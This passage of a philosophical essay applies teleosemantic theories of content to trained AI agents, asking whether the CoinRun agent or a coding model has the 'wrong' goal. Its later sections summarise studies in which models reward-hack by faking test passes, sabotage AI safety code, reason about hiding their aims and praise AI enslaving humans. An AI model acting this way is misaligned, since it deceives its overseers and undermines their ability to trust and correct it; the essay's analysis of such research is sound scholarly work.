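His example is a doorbell that rings only when somebody is at the door. If people began to make doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. But the doorbell's purpose would still be to announce visitors, so a ring caused by a squirrel would be a false alarm. Similarly, an animal's learning can recruit a brain state because it indicates food, and that state can later occur when there is no food.

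This strict definition fits neural networks badly. Under it, learning can recruit a state for indicating something only if the state already indicates it, so the state cannot be in error until learning is over. But networks make errors throughout training. Jerry Fodor also questioned whether real cases meet the definition's condition often enough.

Ruth Millikan's version does not require such reliability. She looks at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) point out that her theory also allows for lucky truths. If a beaver slapped its tail by accident just as a wolf arrived, the signal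 would be true. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, and people can misread them, but the rings cannot be false, because nothing produced them for a reader to use.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that a state may have the function of guiding behaviour without representing anything truly or falsely. Mann and Pain reply that truth and falsity explain why the behaviour succeeds or fails. A beaver that dives at an alarm escapes danger if the alarm is true, but only interrupts its meal if it is false. This seems reason enough to call signals true or false, at least simple ones.

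The coin agent has states of this kind. The training algorithm used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, so those estimates were supposed to match the coming reward. The high estimate near a bare end wall was false.

### Beliefs, desires and thermostat settings

Many thermostats show both a reading and a setting. If both are 25 degrees and the room is at 18, the reading is wrong and should change. The setting isn't false, and the room should change to match it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A believer should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas satisfying an unmet desire means changing the world.

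Teleosemantics is sometimes summarised as the claim that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city and not the reverse, even though each matches the other equally well. The cartographer adjusts the map to fit the streets. But this claim mainly covers beliefs and statements. A desire for coffee isn't optimised to reflect the coffee already in the cup, so a teleosemantic theory needs a separate account of desire.

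Millikan's account relies on a distinction between indicative and imperative representations. An indicative representation is supposed to match how things already are. An imperative one is supposed to guide its consumer into making things match it, and its content is the state of affairs the consumer should bring about. Some signals, such as a honey bee's dance, do both. The dance corresponds to the location of food and has the function of sending other bees there. Mann and Pain explain that, on Millikan's view, human beliefs and desires are only the best-known examples of this distinction, which applies to biological systems generally.

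David Papineau explains the content of desires first and uses it to explain the content of beliefs. On his account, a desire's content is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, meaning the effect that led selection to favour the ability to form desires of that type. A desire has the content *that we have food* if earlier desires of its type lasted because they got people fed. The content of a belief is then whatever must be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind the action is that there is food in the fridge, because going there will satisfy the desire only if that is true.

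The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several difficulties for this account. People may want sex without wanting babies, even though selection may have favoured the desire because it led to babies. Some desires, such as the desire for rain tomorrow, can't help bring about what is desired. Selection also cannot have favoured a new desire for its effects, and probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots for horns. Papineau can reply that concepts get their content from the old desires that contain them, and that people combine these concepts to form new desires. He would then have to explain why some desires get their content from their parts and others directly from selection. Any similar account of language models would also need this reply, because users constantly give them tasks that never came up in training.

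Dretske explained desire through reinforcement. Roughly, an animal wants water if it is in a state in which getting water strengthens the behaviour that led to it. A rat will learn to press a lever for water when it is thirsty, but not when it has drunk its fill. Similarly, touching the coin during training strengthened the behaviour that had led there. But the training program's reward function and update rule made the coin reinforcing, and the trained network contains neither. On Dretske's account, then, one could say that the network and the training program together wanted the coin, and that running right was a habit they acquired in pursuit of it. The trained network, which later ran past misplaced coins, would not want anything by itself.

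### Does the coin agent want the coin?

Suppose that training selected the coin agent's dispositions because they led it to the coin, and not because they led it to the right-hand end. This is a large assumption, since the coin was at the right-hand end on every training level. On Papineau's theory, the state that drives the agent to the right would then be a desire for the coin. By his rule for beliefs, the agent would also believe that the coin is on the right, because running right satisfies that desire only if the coin is there. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent would still have the goal it was meant to have, but it would run the wrong way because it falsely believes that the coin is on the right.

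A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski suggests that Millikan's theory can misidentify what a brain state represents. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy the sensation so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads solely for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, not red, because only the absence of snorf made climbing the hill beneficial. But the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag even if it were planted in a crowd of snorf.

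The coin agent closely resembles the kimu. Running right brought reward because the coin was there, just as climbing the hill helped the kimu survive because the snorf were not there. Moving the coin, like planting the flag, separates what guides the behaviour from what made it successful. The agent then runs past a coin in plain view, and Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. An agent that wanted the coin and was only mistaken about its position should respond when the coin appears in front of it.

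Millikan accepts the consequence about the kimu. She asks how a tortoise could represent something as food if it could represent only properties that affect its senses, since nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that content should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. One could similarly argue that wanting a coin makes better sense of crossing a dangerous level than wanting to be further to the right. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a desire to watch the sunrise is reason enough to climb a hill, and Price's reading doesn't rationally explain why the kimu would rush to join the snorf. This objection is even stronger for the coin agent, because its behaviour on the new levels is what people want to explain.

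Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, reach a similar conclusion about a program that decides which loans a bank should grant. Its programmers first train it to predict which borrowers will default, then penalise it according to how much each mistake costs, and finally give it feedback only on the bank's overall finances. Cappelen and Dever argue that the program still looks for some other property of loans, and that it does so because loans with that property improve the bank's finances. They compare it to a human adviser hired to do the same job. If he explained his success by saying that he looks for loans that improve the bank's finances, the bank would think he was withholding something. If this is right, the agent learned to run right because of the coin, but the coin is not its goal.

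These arguments favour the view that the coin agent's goal is to go right. But neither reading implies that the agent has the wrong goal. If its goal is to get the coin, it has the right goal and fails to achieve it, and if its goal is to go right, it succeeds every time it reaches the end wall.

Desires cannot go wrong in the way beliefs can. A belief that doesn't match the world is false, but a desire that doesn't match the world is only unsatisfied, and a desire for the wrong thing doesn't misrepresent anything. If someone sets the thermostat in a nursery to 35 degrees, the setting is dangerous, but the facts that make it a setting of 35 degrees don't also make it a mistake. Teleosemantics can explain why the critic's estimate was false, because the estimate was supposed to match the reward. It can also explain what would satisfy the actor's goal, but that doesn't explain why the actor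 should have had a different goal.

### Judging the mechanism that forms the goals

A defender of teleosemantics could look for the missing standard in whatever produced the goal. Soon after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a large moving thing nearby, usually its mother. The mechanism behind this attachment presumably evolved because it kept goslings close to their mothers. A gosling that hatches in front of a farmer may follow the farmer's boots. Its desire is satisfied whenever it catches up with the boots, and it need not believe anything false. But the mechanism was supposed to attach it to its mother, so in one clear sense the gosling has the wrong goal.

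Millikan's idea of derived functions extends this to new goals. The mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal sits on. If a chameleon sits on a fabric that no chameleon has met, the resulting pattern has the function of matching that fabric, even though no ancestor had that pattern. The pattern derives its function from the mechanism and the circumstances. A mechanism for forming goals could similarly give a function to a goal that no earlier agent had.

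In the coin agent's case, the mechanism is the training algorithm together with the reward. Suppose its function is to produce agents that pursue whatever the reward function rewards. The reward function rewarded touching the coin, so the mechanism was supposed to produce an agent that pursues the coin. It produced one that pursues the right-hand end instead, so that agent has the wrong goal.

This verdict was unavailable on the simpler theory, but it depends on how one describes the mechanism's function. The algorithm adjusts a network to raise reward on the training levels. If that is its function, it succeeded, because running right reliably led to the coin on those levels. The result is a failure only if the algorithm was also supposed to prepare the agent for levels where the coin is somewhere else, and nothing in how the algorithm works shows that it was.

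Evolutionary history settles such questions for the gosling's mechanism, but the training algorithm gets its function from people, so a goal derived from that function depends on human intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this dependence would make a theory of how content first arises circular. A theory about machines can accept functions that come from people, since people already have minds, but then those people's intentions set the standard for the agent's goal.

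The repair would work better if the training algorithm had a selection history of its own. An automated search might try thousands of learning algorithms on many different games and keep those whose agents scored best. If the search tested each agent on levels where the designers had moved the target, the surviving algorithm would have been kept because its agents went for the target anyway. A coin agent that ran to the right would then be a failure of that algorithm, much as the gosling following the boots is a failure of imprinting. But if the search tested agents only on levels like the ones they had trained on, the algorithm's history would give no reason to call the coin agent a failure.

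Even then, one can ask what makes the search's own scoring right. Cappelen and Dever describe a version of the loan program that can change how it scores its own decisions. The programmers give it a second-order rule for judging which scoring methods work well, and they could add a third-order rule for judging the second. Cappelen and Dever see no limit to the number of levels. They are concerned with what the program's verdicts mean, but the same structure causes trouble for goals. Each rule sets a standard for the level below it, and the standard for everything beneath the highest rule comes only from whoever wrote that rule. For most trained systems the series ends with a person, whereas for goslings it ends in natural selection, which has no further function that it could fail to perform.

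### Whether language models have functions directed at the world

One might ask whether a language model's states are about the world at all before asking whether its goals are right. Cappelen and Dever discuss this first question using an imaginary credit-scoring network, SmartCredit, which classifies an applicant called Lucie as high risk. They suggest that some state of the network attributes this property to her if the state has the function of producing judgements that guide action. That function could come from the designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the system, or from the aims of the people and the system taken together. They do not choose among these sources, but they propose preferring whichever would give the network's interpreters the most knowledge.

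That test suits outputs meant to inform someone, but it is less helpful for goals. The most informative description of the coin agent is probably that it runs to the right, since this predicts what it will do, but it leaves open which goal the agent is supposed to have.

The main dispute about language models is whether training on next-word prediction gives them any function directed at the world. Butlin argued in 2021, on teleosemantic grounds, that it doesn't, because the task concerns only relations between words. He has since modified his position. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the earlier argument as it applies to a model's mental states, though he thinks a model's words can have meaning because they belong to an existing language. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing.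 The model would plausibly learn to predict that language very well, so success at prediction doesn't show that a model represents anything beyond the text.

But unlike Grindrod's artificial language, much ordinary text has the patterns it has because of how the world is. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could therefore be an efficient way to predict the next word, as when some grasp of physics helps a model predict a physics textbook. If training strengthened an internal state because the state improved predictions by tracking something outside the text, then tracking that thing would be part of the state's function. Likewise, pumping blood is a heart's function even though selection ultimately favours it for its contribution to survival.

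The best evidence they cite comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board. This shows that the model used the information to make its predictions. A sceptic could still say that the board is a pattern in the lists of moves and not a part of the world beyond them, so the experiment is stronger evidence of internal representation than of contact with physical things.

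Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whose proposal Grindrod discusses, are more cautious about prediction alone. They require a causal link between a model's states and what those states are about, and they think text can provide one, much as old books connect a modern reader to Aristotle. They also require a function that involves the world, and they suggest three ways in which a model could acquire one:

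- People rate its answers for truth, and further training makes true answers more likely.
- A user's prompt includes a worked example, which sets a standard of correctness for the task.
- The model infers such a standard from its training text in a narrow domain, as GPT-4 apparently did with noughts and crosses.

Grindrod objects to relying on the ratings. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before they were fine-tuned on ratings, and he finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model's outputs have content. This objection is weaker now that companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It was also doubtful from the start, because the amount of training that produced a skill does not determine what the skill is for. A brief period of feedback could give an old ability a new function, as when a dog that already barks learns to bark at strangers.

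Training on ratings for truth gives a model's answers the direction of fit of beliefs, because the answers are supposed to match how things are. When a model is instead rewarded for fixing faulty software, training strengthens whatever helps it change the program so that the tests pass. An internal state that guides this work could therefore have the function of bringing about a result, which makes it a candidate for an imperative representation in Millikan's sense. That result might be working software or only passed tests, and the people who later deploy the model may want something different from either.

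Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they call the evidence about desires inconclusive. Desires also require stable dispositions to act, and it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Othello-GPT, for example, keeps track of the board, but it was trained to predict moves, not to win, and the experiments give no sign that it is trying to win. Finding a goal the way researchers found the board representation would require identifying an internal state, altering it, and seeing the system start working towards a different result, using whatever means that result required.

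## Which goal the training selected for

Suppose a language model learned to repair software in a training run where every program that passed its tests also worked. The training rewarded both working software and passed tests, so it isn't obvious from the model's history which of the two it is supposed to produce. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem and have argued about it for more than thirty years, usually with a frog as the example.

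### Flies and small dark things

A frog feeds by flicking its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor asked what the mechanism behind this is supposed to detect. If the small dark moving things in the frog's habitat were reliably flies, then snapping at such things helped the frog's ancestors exactly as much as snapping at flies did. Fodor concluded in 1990 that one can describe the mechanism's function either way. The choice of description determines whether a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. It has if it was looking for flies, but not if it was looking for small dark moving things. If that choice depends on which description somebody prefers, the frog's evolutionary history does not provide a standard for what counts as a mistake.

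The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of Fred Dretske's that comes closer to the coin agent. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. In their habitat, this takes them down into sediment with very little oxygen, where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. One could say that the magnets wrongly indicated where the oxygen was, or that their only function was to follow the local magnetic field, which they did perfectly.

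The coin agent's training leaves at least three candidates for what it is supposed to do:

- touch the coin;
- reach the right-hand end of the level;
- raise the reward signal, which is the number that the game passes to the training algorithm.

On the training levels, an agent that reached the right-hand end, touched the coin or raised the reward signal did all three. Moving the coin separates reaching the right-hand end from the other two. If the game is still computing rewards, touching the coin is the only way to raise the signal, so an agent that runs past it fails by both of those standards. An agent can do one of these two without the other only if the scoring goes wrong or the agent interferes with it.

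According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the indeterminacy problem has done much to persuade people that naturalistic theories of content may be doomed, and many attempted solutions have not removed the worry. A trained agent is in some ways an easier case than a frog, because its whole training history is on record and some of the argument is simple mathematics.

### What the feedback leaves open

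Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two reward functions. Each assigns a number to every step, where a step goes from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to a new state $s'$. Suppose they assign the same number to every step that is possible on the training levels. The return of a policy $\pi$ in training is then

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $i$ is 1 or 2 and the average covers the training levels and any chance in the game or the policy. Whatever $\pi$ does, it can only take steps that are possible on those levels. The two sums therefore agree term by term on every path, and

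$$J_1(\pi) = J_2(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Suppose $R_1$ gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and $R_2$ gives a reward of 10 for reaching the spot beside the end wall, with the episode ending in either case. As long as the coin is always on that spot, the algorithm receives the same rewards from both functions. Training once with each function, using the same random choices, would therefore produce networks with identical weights, no matter how long the training on those levels continued.

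A similar argument applies to policies. Two policies that act alike in every state they reach in training earn the same return, even if they would act differently elsewhere. Shah and colleagues point out that which one training produces must then depend on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends to find first) and on chance, such as its random starting weights.

One might hope to avoid the problem by reading the goal off the reward function, since somebody wrote that down. A classic result by Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), shows that this takes some care. Programmers often add small rewards for progress, because an agent that gets nothing until the end learns slowly. These additions can backfire. Ng, Harada and Russell recount the case of a simulated cyclist that received a reward for riding towards its destination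 and no penalty for riding away, and that learned to ride in circles. They showed that an addition $F$ is safe if it has the form

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number. Over an episode of $T$ steps the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is 0 once the episode has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. That depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. They also proved that any addition of another form changes the best policies in some environment.

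In a level with squares numbered from 0 to 5, no discounting, and $\Phi$ equal to the number of the agent's square, each step to the right now adds 1 to the reward and each step back subtracts 1. If the coin is on square 5, an agent that runs straight to it collects 4 on the way, then gets 10 for the coin and loses 4 as the episode ends, for a total of 10. If the coin is on a ledge and the agent runs underneath it to square 5, it collects 5 and loses all 5 when time runs out, for a total of 0. This reward function rewards almost every step to the right, but the best policy is still to get the coin, wherever it is. Two reward functions can therefore set the same task despite differing on nearly every step, and agreeing on every training step doesn't guarantee that they do.

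### Twenty levels in a thousand

Moving the coin in a few training levels separates the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end. Suppose there are 1,000 levels, each coin is worth one point with no discounting, and the coin is well off the direct route in 20 levels. An agent that always gets the coin scores 1,000. An agent that heads for the right-hand end and misses all 20 misplaced coins scores 980. The difference is only 2%, but it means the training favours getting the coin.

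Training can favour a goal that the agent doesn't learn. Until the agent stumbles on a misplaced coin, those 20 levels give it no reward, and the algorithm has no successful attempt to reinforce. Langosco and colleagues found that misplacing the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference in practice, but an agent could in principle finish its training with a score of 980 and still head for the end. By a historical standard that agent would have the wrong goal, because going for the coin would have scored higher.

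Shah and colleagues describe a real agent in roughly this position. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Its training had included the information that only apples earn points, but an agent that valued shields for their own sake did well enough on short episodes that training left this preference in place. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

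A historical standard gives a sensible result here. Training kept the habit of collecting shields because shields prevented losses to monsters, so the habit is for protection, and it achieves nothing when there are no monsters left.

More varied levels rule out more goals, but no finite set of levels rules out all but one. If none of the 1,000 training levels had a purple sky, the agent might be supposed to touch the coin, or to touch the coin except on levels with a purple sky. A defender of the historical approach can reasonably dismiss goals like the second. Purple skies played no part in training, so they can't explain why the agent's dispositions lasted. This reply depends on distinguishing what caused success from what merely accompanied it.

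### Selection of and selection for

In 1984, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. Balls of different sizes sit at the top of a tube with several floors, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls got through due to their size, and their colour made no difference.

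Most philosophers who discuss Fodor's objection think this answers a good part of it. Two properties can always occur together even though only one of them caused a trait to be selected. CoinRun gave the agent a reward of 10 for touching the coin. If the experimenters had removed the wall, the agent would still have received 10 for touching the coin, but if they had removed the coin, it would have received nothing for running to the end. So there was selection of agents that reach the wall, but selection for touching the coin.

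Sober's distinction is compatible with the equal-return argument, because the argument concerns the feedback that the agent received and the distinction concerns what caused that feedback. But together they have an odd consequence. The two training runs discussed earlier, one with a reward for the coin and one with a reward for reaching the end, produce the same network. By Sober's test, the first network is for touching the coin and the second is for reaching the end, although the networks are identical and the runs differ only in a line of code that never changed the feedback on any training level. People who object to what the historical theory implies about chance duplicates will probably object even more to this.

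Fodor later objected that some properties always occur together, so no history of selection can separate them. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, and selection cannot favour a response to one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that two properties can play different parts in a history of selection if they differ in what they can cause. If they don't, they may well be one property under two names. The coin and the wall clearly differ in what they can cause.

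A more important limitation of Sober's test is that it removes only side effects. Karen Neander illustrates this with a gene in antelopes. Suppose the gene changed the shape of their haemoglobin, so their blood took up more oxygen, so they could live on higher ground, so they found richer pasture in summer, so they were healthier and had more young. Every stage helped the gene spread, so there was selection for all of them. The coin agent's training has the same structure. The agent ran right, so it touched the coin, so the reward signal rose, so the algorithm strengthened whatever had made it run right. The test rules out the wall, as it does the colour of the balls. But it doesn't rule out running right, which is how the agent got to the coin, or raising the signal, which is how touching the coin changed the agent.

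### Three ways to choose a link

Theories of content need a rule for choosing one link in such a chain. Neander's rule for perception relies on what a system can respond to. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity the eyes never had. So the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. If the trained coin agent never came to respond to the sight of the coin, as the critic's estimates suggest, then by the same reasoning its perceptual states represent whatever visible features guide it to the right, and it misperceives nothing when it runs past a coin. Neander's rule covers perception and not goals, so this does not show that the agent has the right goal, but it does not support the claim that the agent has the wrong one either.

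Ruth Millikan's rule relies on what had to be true for the behaviour to succeed. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the frog represents food. Running right earned reward only when the coin was there, which favours the coin. But success depends on many conditions. To benefit from a catch, the frog also needed a fly free of disease, no crow nearby, and oxygen and gravity. Millikan can exclude constant background conditions such as gravity because she counts only those that normally vary along with the representation. This works well for the frog, since flies come and go. But on the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so her way of excluding gravity may exclude the coin's position as well. She could reply that the coin's distance from the agent did vary, but the distance to the right-hand end varied by practically the same amount.

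Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a rule that suits trained agents better. He calls an outcome a task function if it meets two conditions. First, the system produces the outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. Second, either the outcome has stabilised the system's behaviour, through natural selection, through learning from feedback or by keeping an organism alive, or somebody designed the system to produce it. Shea also requires the outcome to contribute directly to stabilising the behaviour. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it will reach again, but only getting the grape does so directly. In the coin agent, running right corresponds to moving the arm, and touching the coin to getting the grape.

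He also describes a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools. Nearly all the pools in its habitat are inside pitcher plants, which the frog finds by sight and smell. On some theories of content, an animal represents whatever explains the regular pattern in the information that reaches it, which for this frog is pitcher plants. Shea argues that the frog represents water, because its spawning succeeds in any suitable pool, whether or not the pool is in a plant. On a level with a misplaced coin, the coin agent is like a frog that passes a good pool on its way to a dry pitcher plant.

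| Rule | What the frog's state represents | What it favours for the coin agent | Is running past the coin an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander: what the system can respond to | something small, dark and moving | visible signs of the way right | No |
| Millikan: what success required | food | the coin, unless its position counts as background | Probably |
| Shea: what stabilised the behaviour directly | a flying insect or flying food | the coin | Yes |

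Shea's verdict on the coin agent is the most plausible of the three because it explains why the agent runs at all. However, while the training levels had different pits and enemies, the coin was always in the same place relative to the end. The agent therefore got the coin robustly across different obstacles, but had no practice at getting it anywhere else. Shea allows robustness to come in degrees, so the coin is still the best candidate for the goal, though the case for it is weaker than if its position had varied.

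He also accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. History may not determine whether an ordinary frog represents flies or flying nutritious objects, and he doesn't object to this in so simple a creature. It would be equally harmless if history left open whether the coin agent is supposed to touch coins or round yellow objects that behave like coins. Indeterminacy between the coin and the reward signal would be harder to dismiss.

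### Reward as the thing selected for

Reinforcement learning textbooks sometimes describe reward as the agent's own goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, quote the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which such an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". They also examine the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes can be described well as maximising the expected total of some reward. The hypothesis is true only under certain conditions, for example that the preferences behind the goal rank every pair of outcomes, which excludes anyone who thinks that some values, such as happiness and justice, cannot be compared. Even when those conditions are met, the hypothesis is about how people can write a goal as a reward function, and it does not imply that an agent trained on that function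 wants reward.

The stronger argument for the signal is that training favours it over the coin whenever the two differ, because the algorithm has access only to the signal. Suppose the coin is in its usual place in all 1,000 levels, but a bug in 20 of them gives a point for jumping into a certain corner and nothing for the coin. An agent that pursues points scores 1,000, and one that pursues the coin scores 980. Experimenters can rule out the right-hand end as the goal by moving the coin, but no training level can favour the coin over the signal.

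Shea accepts a similar result for animals. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain. He holds that the rat has acquired a new task function because learning stabilised the behaviour, even though it does the rat no good and evolution did not favour it. By the same reasoning, a language model that earned reward by writing programs that pass their tests by cheating has acquired the function of writing such programs. Engineers call this reward hacking and treat it as a fault. On a purely historical standard, however, the model is doing what its training selected it to do, and a version that stopped cheating would be defective.

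There are several ways to resist this conclusion:

1. The signal may be invisible to the agent. The coin agent saw pixels, and nobody showed it the score. This is a good reason to doubt that its learned goal was reward, but a poor reason to deny that raising reward is its function, since frogs cannot detect nutritional value either.
2. Reward may be too general to be a function. Every disposition that training keeps has helped to raise reward, just as every trait that natural selection keeps has helped to produce offspring, and we still say that hearts are for pumping. This works well for the parts of an agent. It is less convincing for the whole agent, where the thing that all the parts contribute to is just what one would expect the goal to be, and on Butlin's account learning gives a system goals only if it has the function of promoting feedback such as reward.
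3. The explanation can stop earlier. Shea points out that people in experiments learn to do whatever earns them money, and that one can explain their behaviour by the money without explaining why money has this effect on them. Similarly one could explain the coin agent's behaviour by the coin, and treat the signal as part of the mechanism that made coins reinforcing.

The last reply works best for the coin agent, where touching the coin raised the reward signal in every training episode. It doesn't work for the software model, because passing the test was what reliably came before reward, and in some episodes the program was broken. If cheating succeeded during training, it has a function, but if it never did, the training history doesn't settle whether cheating has one, since working software and passed tests were both steps leading to reward. People who call the cheating a malfunction are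 therefore relying on something besides the training history, most obviously what the programmers wanted.

### Which part of the history

The software model's earlier training may not supply the missing standard, because the stages of a language model's training can reward opposite behaviour. Raters may have preferred a model that admits it could not fix a bug, while the later coding tasks gave no reward for admissions and full reward for a faked pass.

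Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith's rule for flightless birds is that only recent selection counts. Cappelen and Dever's loan program shows what this rule would mean for machines. After programmers start penalising the program for the cost of its mistakes, it may predict more defaults that never happen. Cappelen and Dever point out that these predictions are errors only if the program's verdicts are still about default. If its "yes" now means that a loan is safe from *costly* default, the program is not making more mistakes, because the new scoring rule has changed what counts as a correct verdict. By the same reasoning, if a final round of training rewarded faked passes, faking them would be correct, and whoever trained the model last would always have set the standard, even by accident.

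Recent selection also leaves much of what a model does untested. A round of training on code, for example, doesn't test how the model would comfort someone who is grieving. The same question arises in biology when a trait has no variants left for selection to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Schwartz's suggestion that such a trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful. An animal's trait is useful if it helps the animal survive and reproduce. It is much less clear what "useful" means for a trait of a language model, which could help the model's users, increase its developer's income or raise the model's own score.

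If an agent never stops learning, the goal its training selected for can also depend on when one asks. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees in a small world where trees grow back more slowly the fewer there are. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". It then got good enough to clear nearly all the trees in most copies of its world, and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the trees alone when there were few. Its later history makes felling the last trees look like a mistake, but just before the collapse everything in its history had favoured more chopping, so a standard based on the history so far could not have identified the mistake in time to prevent it.

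Shea says that the sources of function can conflict, and he does not rank them. He says the functions with the most explanatory value are those that several sources support together, as when evolution, learning and survival all favour finding food. For a language model, this suggests that a goal favoured by every stage of training, such as writing intelligible sentences, has the best claim to be the right one. This standard would not settle whether the model should admit failure if the stages disagreed about it, and people most want answers to questions of that sort.

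### The same reward under different instructions

Experiments since 2025 have shown that a language model's learned goals depend on more than which of its outputs earn reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one such experiment in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. One way to cheat was to make a program quit early with a code that signals success, so that its tests appeared to have passed.

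The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned it reward. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims.

They then repeated the training with a different instruction, which told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks where it could, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Their explanation is that pretraining text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat against people's wishes becomes more like a bad character in general, and that giving the model permission breaks this association.

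The grader rewarded the same tricks in both runs, and nobody could have predicted the difference in the models' later behaviour from a list of what it rewarded. The equal-return argument does not strictly apply here, though, because the two models read different instructions and so were not in the same states. The tests measured behaviour in specific situations, some of them artificial, so the results are better evidence of changed dispositions than of one definite new goal.

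By a selected-effects standard, the cheating has the same function in both models, because in both runs training kept it for making the grader report success. The sabotage was a side effect of something that training selected, like the thumping of a heart, and a side effect is a malfunction only if it interferes with something the system is supposed to do. By this standard, then, the cheating is not a fault, and the sabotage is at most indirectly one. One could describe the histories more finely and say that the second run selected for cheating *with permission*, in which case the functions would differ. But that difference depends on how one chooses to describe the disposition, and measurements of the models' behaviour cannot settle that choice.

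Supervised training gives similar results. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the assistant's code stayed the same but the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later wrote in English capitals if that instruction was absent. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so the model learned only to use capitals.

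Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's experiment in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) is the hardest case for a historical standard. They gave a model programming problems with an instruction that encouraged cheating, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the honest answers with the instruction removed. The model cheated more often afterwards. They attribute this to the reasoning in the training data, which discussed cheating more than usual even when the model decided against it. Every final answer was honest, so a standard based only on those answers implies that the model was supposed to be honest and is failing. A standard that also counts the reasoning implies that training reinforced thinking about cheating as well, and it is unclear what that thinking was for.

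## Functions that come from designers, deployers and users

Programmers who call a model's cheating a malfunction usually mean that they wanted working software and didn't get it. They are judging the model by what they wanted from it, which is how people judge most of the things they make. If what they wanted is the standard, training was only their way of trying to get it, and nobody needs to study the reasoning in the training data to find out what the model is supposed to do.

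### What a made thing is for

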